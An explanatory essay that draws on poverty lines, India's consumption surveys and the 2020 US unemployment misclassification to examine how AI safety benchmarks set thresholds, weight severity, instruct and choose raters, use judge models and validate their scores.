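The revision changed the estimated level of poverty much more than the trend. The Bank raised its estimate by 6 percentage points for 1990 and by 1.5 for 2022, so the fall in poverty between those years now looks larger. The World Bank's *Poverty* page lists the latest figure as 811 million people in 2026.

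The Bank also publishes two higher poverty lines, meant for middle-income countries. In the same update, the number of people below the lower one fell by 180 million, while the number below the upper one rose by 258 million, so whether measured poverty rose or fell depends on the line. The Bank's website lets readers choose their own line and see the result, which is probably the best answer to anyone who thinks $3.00 is the wrong one.

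### What a headcount leaves out

All these figures are headcounts, which give the number or share of people below a line. The economist Amartya Sen objected in 1976 that a headcount does not measure how poor the poor are. If someone already below the line loses half their income, the headcount stays the same. It can even fall when the poorest lose money. Suppose the line is $3.00 a day, and one person has $0.60 and another $2.40. Transferring the first person's $0.60 to the second lifts the second to the line and cuts the number of poor people from two to one.

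In 1984 James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke published a formula that answers the objection. It measures how far each poor person is below the line, as a share of the line, and raises that share to a chosen power:

P(α) = (1/N) × Σ ((z − yᵢ) / z)^α

Here N is the whole population, z is the poverty line and yᵢ is the income of poor person i. The sum covers only people below the line. The power α determines how much weight the poorest receive.

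When α is 0, every poor person counts as 1 and the formula gives the headcount rate. When α is 1, each person counts in proportion to their shortfall, and the formula gives the poverty gap index, which Our World in Data (2026) charts for extreme poverty. When α is 2, the formula squares each shortfall, so one very poor person outweighs several who are just below the line.

Three invented villages illustrate the differences. Each has ten residents, two of whom live below a poverty line of $3.00 a day.

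| Village | Incomes of the two poor residents | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | $2.70 and $2.70 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Central | $1.50 and $1.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| South | $0.60 and $2.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.068 |

The headcount is the same for every village. The gap index shows that poverty is five times as deep in Central as in North. It also has a practical meaning, since bringing Central's two poor residents up to the line would take $3 a day in total. Only the squared version reflects that one person in South is nearly destitute. If that person's last 60 cents went to their neighbor, the headcount would fall to 0.10, the gap index would not change, and the squared version would rise to 0.10.

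### Severity scales cut into pass or fail

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on the equivalent of a headcount, the proportion of pass-or-fail outcomes such as harmful or harmless. Safety engineers normally describe a risk by its likelihood and severity. A pass-or-fail rate does not measure severity, and it is at best a rough guide to likelihood outside the test.

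Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity. Of these, 14 justified their levels by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The others relied on their developers' judgment, used labels generated by a language model or gave no reason. By contrast, Orshansky's multiplier was based on a survey, though it was open to dispute.

The review counts benchmarks, not how often anyone uses them, so it can't show how companies grade responses internally. Some may keep detailed severity scores but publish only the pass rate, as if a statistics office surveyed every household's income but published only the number of poor people.

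The exact threshold matters most when many responses score close to it. A grader using a 0-to-10 scale might give the answer about safer injection a 4 or a 5. Answers like this account for part of the gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, so a slightly more lenient threshold could have narrowed it without any change in either model.

### Grades that depend on other models

Turning a benchmark's harm rate into a grade requires another threshold, because someone has to decide how many harmful responses are too many. Like a poverty line, this threshold can be absolute or relative.

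MLCommons used both relative and fixed thresholds in version 1.0 of its AILuminate benchmark. For grades below the top one, it compared each model's share of violating responses with that of a reference system built from openly available models. The top grade had a fixed limit. The last two columns below show the rules applied to two invented reference systems.

| Grade | Share of violating responses | If the reference is 2% | If the reference is 0.5% |
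|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference | 0.1% to 1% | 0.1% to 0.25% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 1% to 3% | 0.25% to 0.75% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference | 3% to 6% | 0.75% to 1.5% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Over 6% | Over 1.5% |

A model with 2% violating responses would be "good" against the first reference system and "poor" against the second, even if its responses did not change. The lower grade is useful to a buyer, who learns that safer models are now available. But someone who wants to know whether the model itself has become more dangerous could easily misread the lower grade as evidence that it has.

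Relative grades are fairly robust to changes in the test. If a new judge model flags twice as many responses, the rates of the tested model and the reference system may both double, in which case the grade stays the same. The fixed limit of 0.1%, however, would become harder to meet. By using relative grades, MLCommons also avoids having to say how much harm is acceptable in absolute terms, which is convenient because AI developers have nothing like a food plan to work it out from.

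But a relative grade can't show that the whole industry is below an acceptable standard. If every model gave usable instructions for poisoning someone in 2% of its responses, each could still earn a "good". For the most serious harms, a fixed limit is more appropriate. Yu and colleagues point to engineering standards that set a target probability of dangerous failure, which a system has to meet however its competitors perform. Such a limit requires a large test. If the limit were 0.1%, or one response in 1,000, a single chance result could decide whether a model passed a test of only 1,000 prompts.

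### Counting severity in an invented test

The poverty formula also works for harmful responses if it measures how far each one scores above a threshold instead of below it. Suppose graders rate the severity of 1,000 responses from each of two models on a scale of 0 to 10, and count any score above 4 as harmful. Model A has 50 responses that score 5, Model B has 20 that score 10, and all the others score 0.

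By headcount, Model A is worse, with a harm rate of 5% against 2%. The alternative is to take each harmful response's excess over the threshold as a share of the largest possible excess:

average excess = (1/N) × Σ ((severity − threshold) / (10 − threshold))

Model A's 50 harmful responses are each 1 point above the threshold out of a possible 6, so its average excess is 50 × 1/6 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.008. Model B's 20 harmful responses are each 6 points above, so its average excess is 20 × 6/6 ÷ 1,000, or 0.020, more than twice Model A's.

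| Threshold | Harm rate, A | Harm rate, B | Average excess, A | Average excess, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 5% | 2% | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| 6 | 0% | 2% | 0 | 0.020 |

If the company moved the threshold to 6, Model A would have a perfect score by either measure, although all 50 of its responses would be as harmful as before. At a threshold of 1, Model A would be slightly worse than Model B even by average excess. Taking severity into account makes the choice of threshold matter less, but the choice still affects the results.

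The calculation also assumes that the points on the scale are equally spaced, so that going from 5 to 6 adds as much harm as going from 9 to 10. This is reasonable for incomes, because each extra dollar is the same amount of money, but severity has no such unit. With the threshold at 4, the calculation treats one response of severity 10 as equal to six of severity 5. If a 5 stands for a vulgar insult and a 10 for working instructions for a bomb, few people would accept that six insults are as harmful as one set of instructions.

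Changing the severity scores can reverse the result even if their order stays the same. If the company had scored Model A's responses 8 instead of 5, those responses would still be above the threshold and less severe than Model B's, but Model A's average excess would rise to 0.033, making it the worse model. The ranking reverses when the score for Model A's responses passes 6.4. Anyone who publishes an average severity therefore needs to explain why each level of severity has the score it does. Only 14 of the 210 benchmarks came with anything close to such an explanation.

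### When a plain headcount is better

A headcount uses only whether each response is above the threshold, so it does not depend on the spacing between scores. This makes it the safer choice when graders can rank responses but cannot say how much worse one is than another. It is also better when graders agree on which responses are unacceptable but score them very differently, because an average would then partly reflect who did the grading.

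For some harms, degrees above the threshold hardly matter. If a model gives a stalker someone's current address, that response should count toward the harm rate whether a grader scores it 8 or 9. Likewise, a filter can only block a response or let it through, so its developers need to know how often it is wrong.

Simple numbers are also easier to use in public debate. It would probably be harder to campaign around the squared poverty gap than around an extreme poverty line of "$1 a day". The Center for Global Development, a think tank, credits that line with bringing global poverty to people's attention, and shows that mentions of "$1 a day" and "global poverty" in books rose together after 1990. Both may have risen partly because interest in the subject was already growing.

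A company can keep the headcount as its headline figure and publish alongside it the share of responses above each point on the scale. These shares don't depend on any assumption about how far apart the points are. If one model has a lower share at every point, it did better on the test wherever the threshold is set. Neither model does in the invented test, because Model A has more responses above 4 and Model B has more above 6. Choosing between them therefore means deciding whether 50 moderately harmful responses are worse than 20 extremely harmful ones.

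## Writing instructions and choosing raters

After a company defines harm and sets a threshold, someone has to read each response and apply both. The wording of the question, the instructions and the choice of rater can all change the result even when the definition stays the same. Statistical agencies have measured how large this effect can be, and one of the clearest cases comes from India.

### Seven days or thirty

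India officially counts people as poor if their household's monthly spending per person is below their state's poverty line. Interviewers for the National Sample Survey ask households to recall what they spent, and for decades they asked about the previous 30 days.

Between 1994 and 1998, the survey's statisticians randomly gave each household either the usual questionnaire or a new one. The new one asked about food and tobacco over the past 7 days, about clothing, durable goods, schooling and hospital costs over the past 365 days, and about everything else over the past 30 days. Only half as many people counted as poor under the new questionnaire, Deaton and Kozel report in *Data and Dogma* (2005). Because the assignment was random, the difference came from the questions.

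Part of the effect came from food, on which households reported a higher rate of spending when they had to think back only a week. The rest came from rare purchases. Suppose a poor family buys school clothes once a year for 600 rupees. The family will usually report nothing if an interviewer asks about the last 30 days, but it will report 600 rupees if asked about the whole year. That adds 50 rupees a month to its recorded spending, which may be enough to lift it over the poverty line. Average reported spending on such goods fell under the yearly question, but it rose among the households that had reported the least.

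Because the experiment could not show which questionnaire was right, the statisticians compared 7-day and 30-day recall of frequent purchases with consumption that interviewers measured directly on daily visits. In rural areas, the 7-day answers were on average 23% higher than the 30-day answers. The 30-day answers were closer to the daily measurements for many important foods, including cereals, but neither period was clearly better overall.

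These results came too late for the large survey of 1999–2000. Officials already knew that the new questionnaire would show less poverty, so the choice of questionnaire became political. As a compromise, interviewers asked every household about food over both 7 and 30 days. People probably adjusted their two answers to match, which spoiled the comparison with earlier surveys. The official poverty rate fell from 36% in 1993–94 to 26%, and researchers argued about how much of the fall was real. In rural India the official fall was about 10 percentage points, while three corrected estimates were roughly 7, 5 and 3 points. Deaton and Kozel concluded that poverty had fallen, but by less than the government reported.

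The dispute returned with the survey of 2022–23. The recall periods were a smaller problem this time, because the 2011–12 survey had used both versions on separate samples. However, The India Forum's *The Great Indian Poverty Debate* (2025) lists several other changes, including a questionnaire that grew from 347 items to 405 and three monthly visits by interviewers instead of one. Both of these changes tend to raise reported spending and so lower measured poverty. Nobody ran the old and new surveys side by side, so the size of the effect is unknown. Estimates of the poverty rate for 2022–23 range from 2.4% to 26.4%, although some of that range probably comes from different poverty lines.

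### Laid-off workers recorded as employed

In spring 2020, the US employment survey kept its main questions about work the same, but many interviewers recorded the answers in the wrong category. After the pandemic closed workplaces, people gave answers like "I work at a sports arena and everything is postponed." Under the survey's rules, such a person is unemployed on temporary layoff if they expect their employer to recall them and could go back. Interviewers should have recorded the reason for the person's absence as "on layoff," but many chose "other reasons," so the survey counted the person as employed.

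In April 2020, 8.1 million employed people were absent from work for "other reasons", compared with an average of 620,000 in the previous four Aprils. The published unemployment rate was 14.7%. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) *Frequently asked questions* (2020), the rate would have been about 19.5% if all 7.5 million extra absent workers had been counted as unemployed. This is an upper limit because some of them owned businesses, and the rules count absent business owners as employed.

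The Bureau did not correct the rate, and BLS's *Update on the misclassification that affected the unemployment rate* explains why. Once an interviewer had chosen "other reasons", the questionnaire skipped the questions about whether the person expected to be recalled and could return to work, so a correction would have had to rely on assumptions about the missing answers. The Bureau also normally accepts answers as recorded, and it knew of no ad hoc change to them in the survey's 80-year history. Changing millions of answers could have looked like manipulation. The Bureau instead published its estimate of the error alongside the official rate. The Los Angeles Times' *The next jobs report might be even more confusing* (2020) observes that this consistency helps give the figures their reputation for reliability, but could leave them with a "permanent asterisk".

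BLS and the Census Bureau, which conducts the interviews, concentrated on preventing new errors. Interviewers received special instructions before the March survey, an email with more detailed examples before April's, and a conference call with their supervisors before May's. The Upjohn Institute's *Will the True Unemployment Rate Please Stand Up?* estimates that interviewers misclassified about 40% of workers on temporary layoff in March, 30% in April and 25% in May. Before the June survey, supervisors gave further training, and programmers added the instructions to the electronic questionnaire. BLS's *Impact of the coronavirus (COVID-19) pandemic on The Employment Situation for June* (2020) reports a published unemployment rate of 11.1% and an upper estimate of 12.3%, so the possible error had shrunk to 1.2 percentage points. The training probably helped, though interviewers were also getting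 used to the situation.

The Bureau could diagnose the problem because interviewers who chose "other reasons" had to type a few words of explanation. An AI company could ask the same of raters who choose a catch-all label. If it finds that raters have misread an instruction, it can also have the same responses labelled again, which the Bureau could not do, because the responses stay on file. It should relabel all of them or a random sample, since relabelling only the results it finds suspicious would bias the harm rate. It should also keep the old labels.

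### Instructions and examples

Raters of AI responses also make mistakes that their instructions should have prevented. In the public dataset DICES, 123 people rated each of 350 conversations between a user and a model. They were supposed to judge only the model's response, however offensive the user had been. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) derived simple rules that predicted each rater's labels and compared them with rules that predicted safety experts' labels. Some raters had consistently marked conversations as unsafe when the user was at fault and the model had responded safely. The researchers inferred this from patterns in the labels without asking the raters, so a few may have understood the instruction and disagreed with it.

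Other disputes came from gaps in the instructions. When a user made an offensive remark, the model sometimes changed the subject. The experts considered this safe, but some raters thought the model should have objected. Raters also disagreed about friendly follow-up questions, which contain nothing harmful but encourage the user to continue.

A labelled example can often settle such a case better than a longer definition. Raters can't tell from a rule against "offensive language" whether a history lesson may quote a slur, but they could from an example with a short reason. For the answer about safer injection, the instructions could include the whole response, its label and an explanation of how much the passages that discourage drug use should count. Examples are most useful close to the threshold, since few raters need help with clear cases such as bomb-making instructions. But raters may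 also judge new responses by their superficial similarity to an example, so the instructions should include pairs of responses that look alike but have different labels.

Raters also need to know what to do when they are unsure. In 2020 the Bureau told interviewers to enter "yes" if the pandemic made a worker uncertain about being recalled within six months. Otherwise, many people whose employers had effectively laid them off would not have counted as unemployed. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof et al., 2026) let raters set aside prompts that were too ambiguous to label, and discarded 11% of the labels, mostly for this reason. This is sensible for training labels, but leaving the hardest cases out of a published harm rate would make the raters appear to agree more than they do.

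### Who the raters are

Some harms are hard to notice without personal experience. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) gives the example of a person with agoraphobia who asks for a list of everything that could go wrong outdoors. A thorough list looks helpful, but it feeds the person's anxiety.

Kim and colleagues collected three models' responses to 175 prompts about disability, 525 in all. Their four raters had personal experience of disability, including limited mobility, low vision and mental illness. Two automated filters, one of them OpenAI's moderation tool, caught only 1% and 2% of the responses the raters labelled harmful. The comparison is a little unfair, since developers built the filters to detect things like hate speech, not bad advice.

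The raters also scored each prompt's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and each gave the highest scores to the categories closest to their own disability. One rater's median score was 2 and another's was 4, but all four ranked the categories in almost the same order. Replacing one rater with another could therefore have changed the amount of harm they reported much more than the kinds of harm they considered worst.

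Raters' age and education may matter too. In one DICES conversation, the user insisted that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The model replied warmly about the wonders of nature and then asked about Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues warn that no one can predict an individual's opinion from such patterns. A company can't hire raters from every group, but it can report who its raters were and whether the groups among them disagreed.

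### Agreement and kappa

With one rater per response, a company cannot see disagreement at all. Kim and colleagues had two people label each response, and the two agreed on 382 of the 525, or 73%. This sounds fairly good. But most of the responses were harmless, so two people who assigned labels at random would also have agreed much of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

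In the published counts, raters flagged an average of about 26% of responses. Two people who flagged 26% at random would both flag 7% and both pass 54%, so they would agree 61% of the time. The real raters agreed 12 percentage points more often, out of a possible 39, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.3. Kim and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.31, with a range from 0.10 to 0.72.

Kappa can also make raters look worse than they are. If two raters each flag only 2% of responses, they will agree on 96% of responses by chance, and even 98% agreement gives a kappa of just 0.49. It is therefore best to publish both kappa and the percentage agreement.

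Labels can also change when a different team reads the same text. Ferrao and colleagues had people relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used safety dataset, and 27.5% of the labels switched between safe and harmful. They had deliberately chosen prompts that were difficult for an automated classifier, so this figure is not an error rate for the whole dataset. The new raters did not always agree with each other (kappa = 0.55), but a model trained on their labels did slightly better on held-out tests than one trained on the old labels, which suggests that the new labels were somewhat more accurate.

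Of all the prompts, 15.2% changed from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe, so the share labeled harmful rose by only about 3 percentage points. Someone who needed only the total might hardly notice the difference, but a company training a filter on these prompts would now have the opposite label on more than a quarter of its examples.

### Carelessness, unclear rules and differing values

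Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement between raters: mistakes in carrying out the task, ambiguous rules and real differences in values. Each cause needs a different remedy, but you can't tell from a kappa of 0.31 which ones are present.

A company can detect careless mistakes by giving raters some items twice. Chew and colleagues give the example of a rater who labels the statement "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true the first time and false the second. That rater probably slipped, perhaps because they were tired. A rater who gives the same wrong answer about vitamin D both times is more likely to lack medical knowledge. To address slips, a company can use breaks and spot checks, and Kim and colleagues limited sessions to 60–90 minutes. If a rater lacks knowledge, the company can train them or choose someone else.

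If careful raters disagree and each can use the instructions to justify their label, the rule is unclear. The company should then rewrite the rule and relabel the affected responses, because giving raters more training on the old rule would not help.

Attentive raters with a clear rule can still disagree because their values differ. Someone then has to decide openly whose judgment should count, because training raters until they all give the same answer would only hide the disagreement. Kim and colleagues believe that differing values caused many of the disagreements in their study. Agreement was lowest on pity, with a kappa of 0.09, and on erasure, which means ignoring a disability where it is relevant. The same instructions produced much better agreement on physical harm and stereotyping. Their explanation is plausible, but the instructions may have been clear about physical harm and vague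 about pity, and only 33 of the responses were to prompts about pity.

Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, disagreement caused by unclear rules is hard to separate from disagreement caused by differing values. Clarifying a rule about pity, for example, may mean taking one side. A company can rewrite the rule and have the same raters try again, but if they now agree, it should still ask whether they were persuaded or were only following the new wording.

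### Two flags out of five

Suppose five raters read the answer about safer injection and two flag it. The same ratings make the answer safe by majority vote but harmful under an any-flag rule, which counts a response as harmful if even one rater objects.

The best way to count the ratings depends on why the two raters objected. If they were careless, it is right to overrule them by majority vote. If they are nurses who noticed a dangerous mistake in the instructions, a majority vote discards very useful information. If the labeling rule was unclear, neither way of counting will fix it.

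DisaBench shows how much this choice can matter with real labels. The two raters disagreed about 143 of the 525 responses, and Kim and colleagues asked a fifth person to decide these cases. They published the second and third rates below, and the other two follow from their counts.

| Treatment of disputed responses | Harmful responses | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 67 of 525 | 12.8% |
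| Leave out | 67 of 382 | 17.5% |
| Let a fifth person decide | 124 of 525 | 23.6% |
| Count as harmful | 210 of 525 | 40.0% |

The highest rate is more than three times the lowest. The three models ranked in the same order under both published methods, so their ranking is more reliable than the rates. The fifth person had experience testing AI models for failures but no experience of living with a disability, and flagged fewer subtle harms than raters with relevant personal experience. A different fifth person might have produced a different rate.

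An any-flag rule, which counts a response as harmful if at least one rater flags it, also gets stricter as raters are added. If each rater wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, independently of the others, five raters will flag 23% of them and ten will flag 40%. The rule is useful for finding possible failures to investigate, or for harms so serious that false alarms are acceptable. A majority vote usually gives a steadier harm rate for publication. The company could also publish the share of responses that at least one rater flagged, so that readers can see how many flagged responses the majority vote excluded.

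### Replacing people with a judge model

Judge models don't get tired as human raters do, but their labels can differ. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label responses about drugs and weapons in BeaverTails, another safety dataset. Each pair of models gave different labels to 10–20% of the responses, even when both models came from the same developer.

A judge model can also be as sensitive to wording as a household in the Indian survey. Ferrao and colleagues used one to check a model's descriptions of what users wanted against descriptions written by people. In early trials they asked for close alignment with the human version, and the judge rejected correct descriptions that used different words, so they rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the meaning mattered.

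They then compared the final version with two people on 100 descriptions. The judge agreed with an expert on 74% (kappa 0.48) and with a second person on 66% (kappa 0.32), while the two people agreed with each other on 80% (kappa 0.60). The judge was useful, but not a full substitute for either person. This task was different from labelling harm, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well judge models label harm.

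A company can reasonably use a judge model where it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. The company should check this separately for each type of harm, because good agreement on fraud could hide poor agreement on privacy. It should also repeat the check when the models being judged start to write differently. Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out that a judge tested on short refusals may misread longer answers that refuse but also explain. People should still rate borderline cases and newly discovered harms. Kim and colleagues released no automated judge with DisaBench because they want people with relevant experience to do the rating.

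### Five benchmarks and five scorers

These choices can change a published score a great deal. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared five safety benchmarks and found that one scorer labelled 97% of a set of responses unsafe, while another labelled only about 12% of the same set unsafe. Each scorer combines a judge model with instructions, a scale and a threshold. The researchers used all five scorers on all five sets of prompts, making 25 combinations for each of the 13 models.

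| Scorer | What it counts as unsafe | Average on its own prompts | Unsafe rate on ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any sort of answer | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 0.211 | about 0.45 |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 0.568 | about 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | A high degree of compliance that violates a policy | 2.5 on a scale of 1 to 5 | about 0.29 |
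| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 0.201 | about 0.12 |

Which scorer is more lenient depends on the prompts. StrongREJECT's scorer gave a much lower average than HarmEval's on its own prompts, but a higher one on ForbiddenQuestions prompts.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared the influence of scorers and prompts by changing one while keeping the other fixed. The median standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 0.155, or about 16 percentage points, when the scorer changed and 0.099 when the prompts changed. The scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models, and the researchers call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

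Clear criteria seemed to make scorers more consistent. JailbreakBench's strict scorer varied least from one set of prompts to another. The scorers disagreed most about answers to HarmEval's prompts, which its developers had selected for toxic language, and agreed more about answers to prompts that asked for something specific. Many of the most disputed answers were refusals that went on to discuss the subject, or explanations without step-by-step instructions, such as an explanation of how someone could misuse a surveillance camera.

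The choice of benchmark also affected which models looked safest, mainly in the middle of the ranking. For this comparison, Khan and Hadfield-Menell left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it rated nearly everything unsafe. Google's Gemma model always ranked among the three safest, and two models whose refusal training had been deliberately removed always ranked among the four least safe. But one model adapted for finance moved across nine positions, and two others, adapted for medicine and finance, each moved across six. A buyer is unlikely to need a benchmark to reject a model that never refuses, but the rankings were least reliable for the harder choice between two ordinary models.

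Khan and Hadfield-Menell also tested whether benchmarks agree about particular types of harm. If two benchmarks measure the same thing when they test privacy, they should rank the models similarly on it. Their privacy rankings should also be more alike than a single benchmark's rankings for privacy and, say, fraud. The table gives the average rank correlation for each comparison, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

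| Type of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
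| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only the first four types pass the test, and by such small margins that testing a few more models could change the result. The low figures in the last three rows are much stronger evidence. A model that does well on privacy in one benchmark may do badly in another, so a company that claims its model protects privacy needs to name the benchmark and explain what counts as a violation in it.

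Khan and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge most of the study's limits. They changed each scorer as a whole, so they cannot tell how much of the effect came from the judge model, the instructions, the examples, the scale or the threshold. They matched types of harm by name, although "privacy" may mean different things in two benchmarks, and they describe this part of the analysis as exploratory. The study did not cover areas such as cybersecurity or biological weapons. The judge models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones might agree more.

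The study also did not have people review the disputed answers, so it shows how far the scorers differ but not which of them is right. In India, statisticians could at least compare the two questionnaires with the daily visits. The nearest equivalent for a benchmark would be to have a panel of qualified people read a random sample of the same answers, and to publish their reasons and disagreements alongside the score.

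## Checking that the score tracks harm

Raters and judge models can follow their instructions and still produce a misleading score, because the prompts may miss important harms or the total may mix unrelated behaviors. The first check is whether the test covers the important harms, since no statistic can reveal a harm the test leaves out. The next checks are whether the behaviors combined in the score are related and how the score relates to general ability. The hardest check is whether the score predicts anything outside the test.

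### Coverage of the harm

To judge coverage, a reviewer needs a definition of the harm, a list of the situations in which it arises, and a reason to think that the prompts represent them. Yu and colleagues built a small test of this kind for how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. They took the relative frequency of the problems from a survey of young people. In some prompts the teenager describes the problem openly, and in others they hint at it, present it as role-play or reveal it over several messages. A test with only open descriptions could rate a model as safe even if the model missed every hint.

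Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only risks the developers already knew about, using triggers fixed in advance. Of the 210, 143 were based on single, isolated exchanges, and only 72 specified which risks they left out. Testing familiar risks is reasonable, but a company that passes such a test can't conclude much about unfamiliar ones.

Benchmarks outside safety have these weaknesses too. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. The paper gives harmlessness as an example. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling to choose their tasks, 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates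 or statistical tests to compare results.

Only 8.1% of these benchmarks were about alignment, the category that includes harmlessness, so the percentages describe the field as a whole. They are also approximate, because agreement between two experts reading the same paper averaged a kappa of 0.52.

### One score for several behaviors

A company that reports a single figure for refusing harmful requests implies that models differ mainly in one respect. If they do, a model that does well on one group of prompts should also do well on the others, after adjusting for difficulty. The single figure is misleading when two models with the same score have opposite strengths.

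Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, ran this check on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard hosted by Stanford University. Four of its five datasets test whether models refuse harmful requests. Three of these barely separated the leaderboard's models, which had average pass rates of 0.92 to 0.94. Such datasets may still reveal an unusually unsafe model, but they are of little use for ranking the rest.

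The fourth dataset, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 0.67, which left enough variation to analyze. Stewart and colleagues used the results of 81 models on 398 prompts, or items. They counted a response as a pass only if both of the leaderboard's judge models gave it a perfect score.

They analyzed the results with item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The method estimates an ability θ for each AI model. For each item it estimates a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones:

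chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If its ability is one point higher, the chance is 73% when a is 1 and 95% when a is 3. If a single ability applies to every item, a model that refuses the most difficult requests should nearly always refuse the easy ones too. A model that refuses every request for malware but readily reproduces copyrighted books doesn't fit this pattern.

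To test whether one ability was enough, Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several versions of the formula to the rest and predicted the hidden results. They did this with five different splits of the data. The table gives the average prediction error (lower is better). The first row and the last column are calculated from the published figures. The last column converts each error into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the formula gave to the actual result.

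| Assumption | Prediction error | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every response has a 67% chance of passing | about 0.63 | 53% |
| One ability, with items differing in difficulty and discrimination | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, with items differing only in difficulty | 0.330 | 72% |
| One ability, with a minimum chance of passing for each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities, one for each type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
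| Seven abilities, one for each subject | 0.255 | 77% |

Using the error of 0.470 for comparison would overstate the case against a single ability. The simpler formula with only difficulty predicted much better, so the more complex one was probably hard to estimate from 81 models. A fairer comparison is between the three-ability formula's error of 0.258 and 0.322, the lowest error for one ability. The three-ability formula still predicted better on all five splits.

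The three types were direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Ability on direct requests had a correlation of 0.785 with ability on embedded requests, but only 0.451 with ability on copyright requests. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a text depends mostly on what a model memorized in training, not on whether it recognizes a request as harmful. When they removed the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one, but only by 0.278 to 0.293. Averaging just the direct and embedded requests therefore loses much less information, so reporting copyright separately would fix most of the problem.

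The audit applies to the leaderboard's version of HarmBench. The dataset's original scoring method, or a less strict definition of a pass, might give a different pattern.

Combining several benchmarks raises the same question. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, estimated models' abilities on eight safety benchmarks and looked for common patterns, or factors. Among the 134 models with complete results, one factor explained 47% of the variation and three explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

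Scores on HarmBench and a similar test, SORRY-Bench, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with performance on a test of over-refusal, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

The names of the factors are less certain than the patterns. The two benchmarks behind "contextual harm" are also the only two of the eight that score responses by simple text matching, so the scoring method may explain part of their similarity. A shared name also doesn't guarantee that benchmarks measure the same thing. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that benchmarks described as privacy tests ranked models differently.

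### Items that favor one developer

Exam designers also check whether a question is harder for one group of students than for equally able students in another. Stewart and colleagues ran the same check on 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. They matched the models on estimated refusal ability and looked for items that one company's models still passed more often. To allow for chance, they simulated 5,000 sets of results with no difference between the companies and flagged only gaps larger than those simulations normally produced.

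They flagged 13 of the 398 items. When they scored direct, embedded and copyright requests separately and matched models on the relevant ability, only one item remained flagged. An alternative method flagged 17 items before these changes and two after them.

The drop could be a side effect of averaging. Suppose two models have the same overall score, but one is better at refusing copyright requests and the other at refusing malware requests. The models will appear to differ unfairly on individual copyright items if they are matched on overall score, but not if they are matched on copyright ability.

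However, the matching could hide real differences between the companies. Stewart and colleagues estimated ability from the same items they were testing, so the estimates could absorb those differences. The groups were also small, and models from one company share training methods, so they are not independent cases. Neither the 13 flags nor the single remaining one is strong evidence of whether HarmBench favors a company.

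This test checks whether any item is unusually hard for one group relative to its overall score. It does not measure which group is safer overall. Closed models averaged 0.776 and open models 0.507, yet the test flagged no items in that comparison.

### An index instead of a hidden trait

A good objection is that a harm score doesn't have to measure a single hidden trait. It could count things that people have agreed to call harmful, just as the unemployment rate counts people who meet a definition. A laid-off steelworker and a graduate looking for a first job both count as unemployed, but nobody assumes that a shared trait causes their survey answers.

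Measurement specialists call this a formative measure. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) explains that the indicators in such a measure together define the construct, and the result is their weighted sum. The indicators don't have to rise and fall together. A price index can include both bread and rent even if bread gets cheaper while rents rise.

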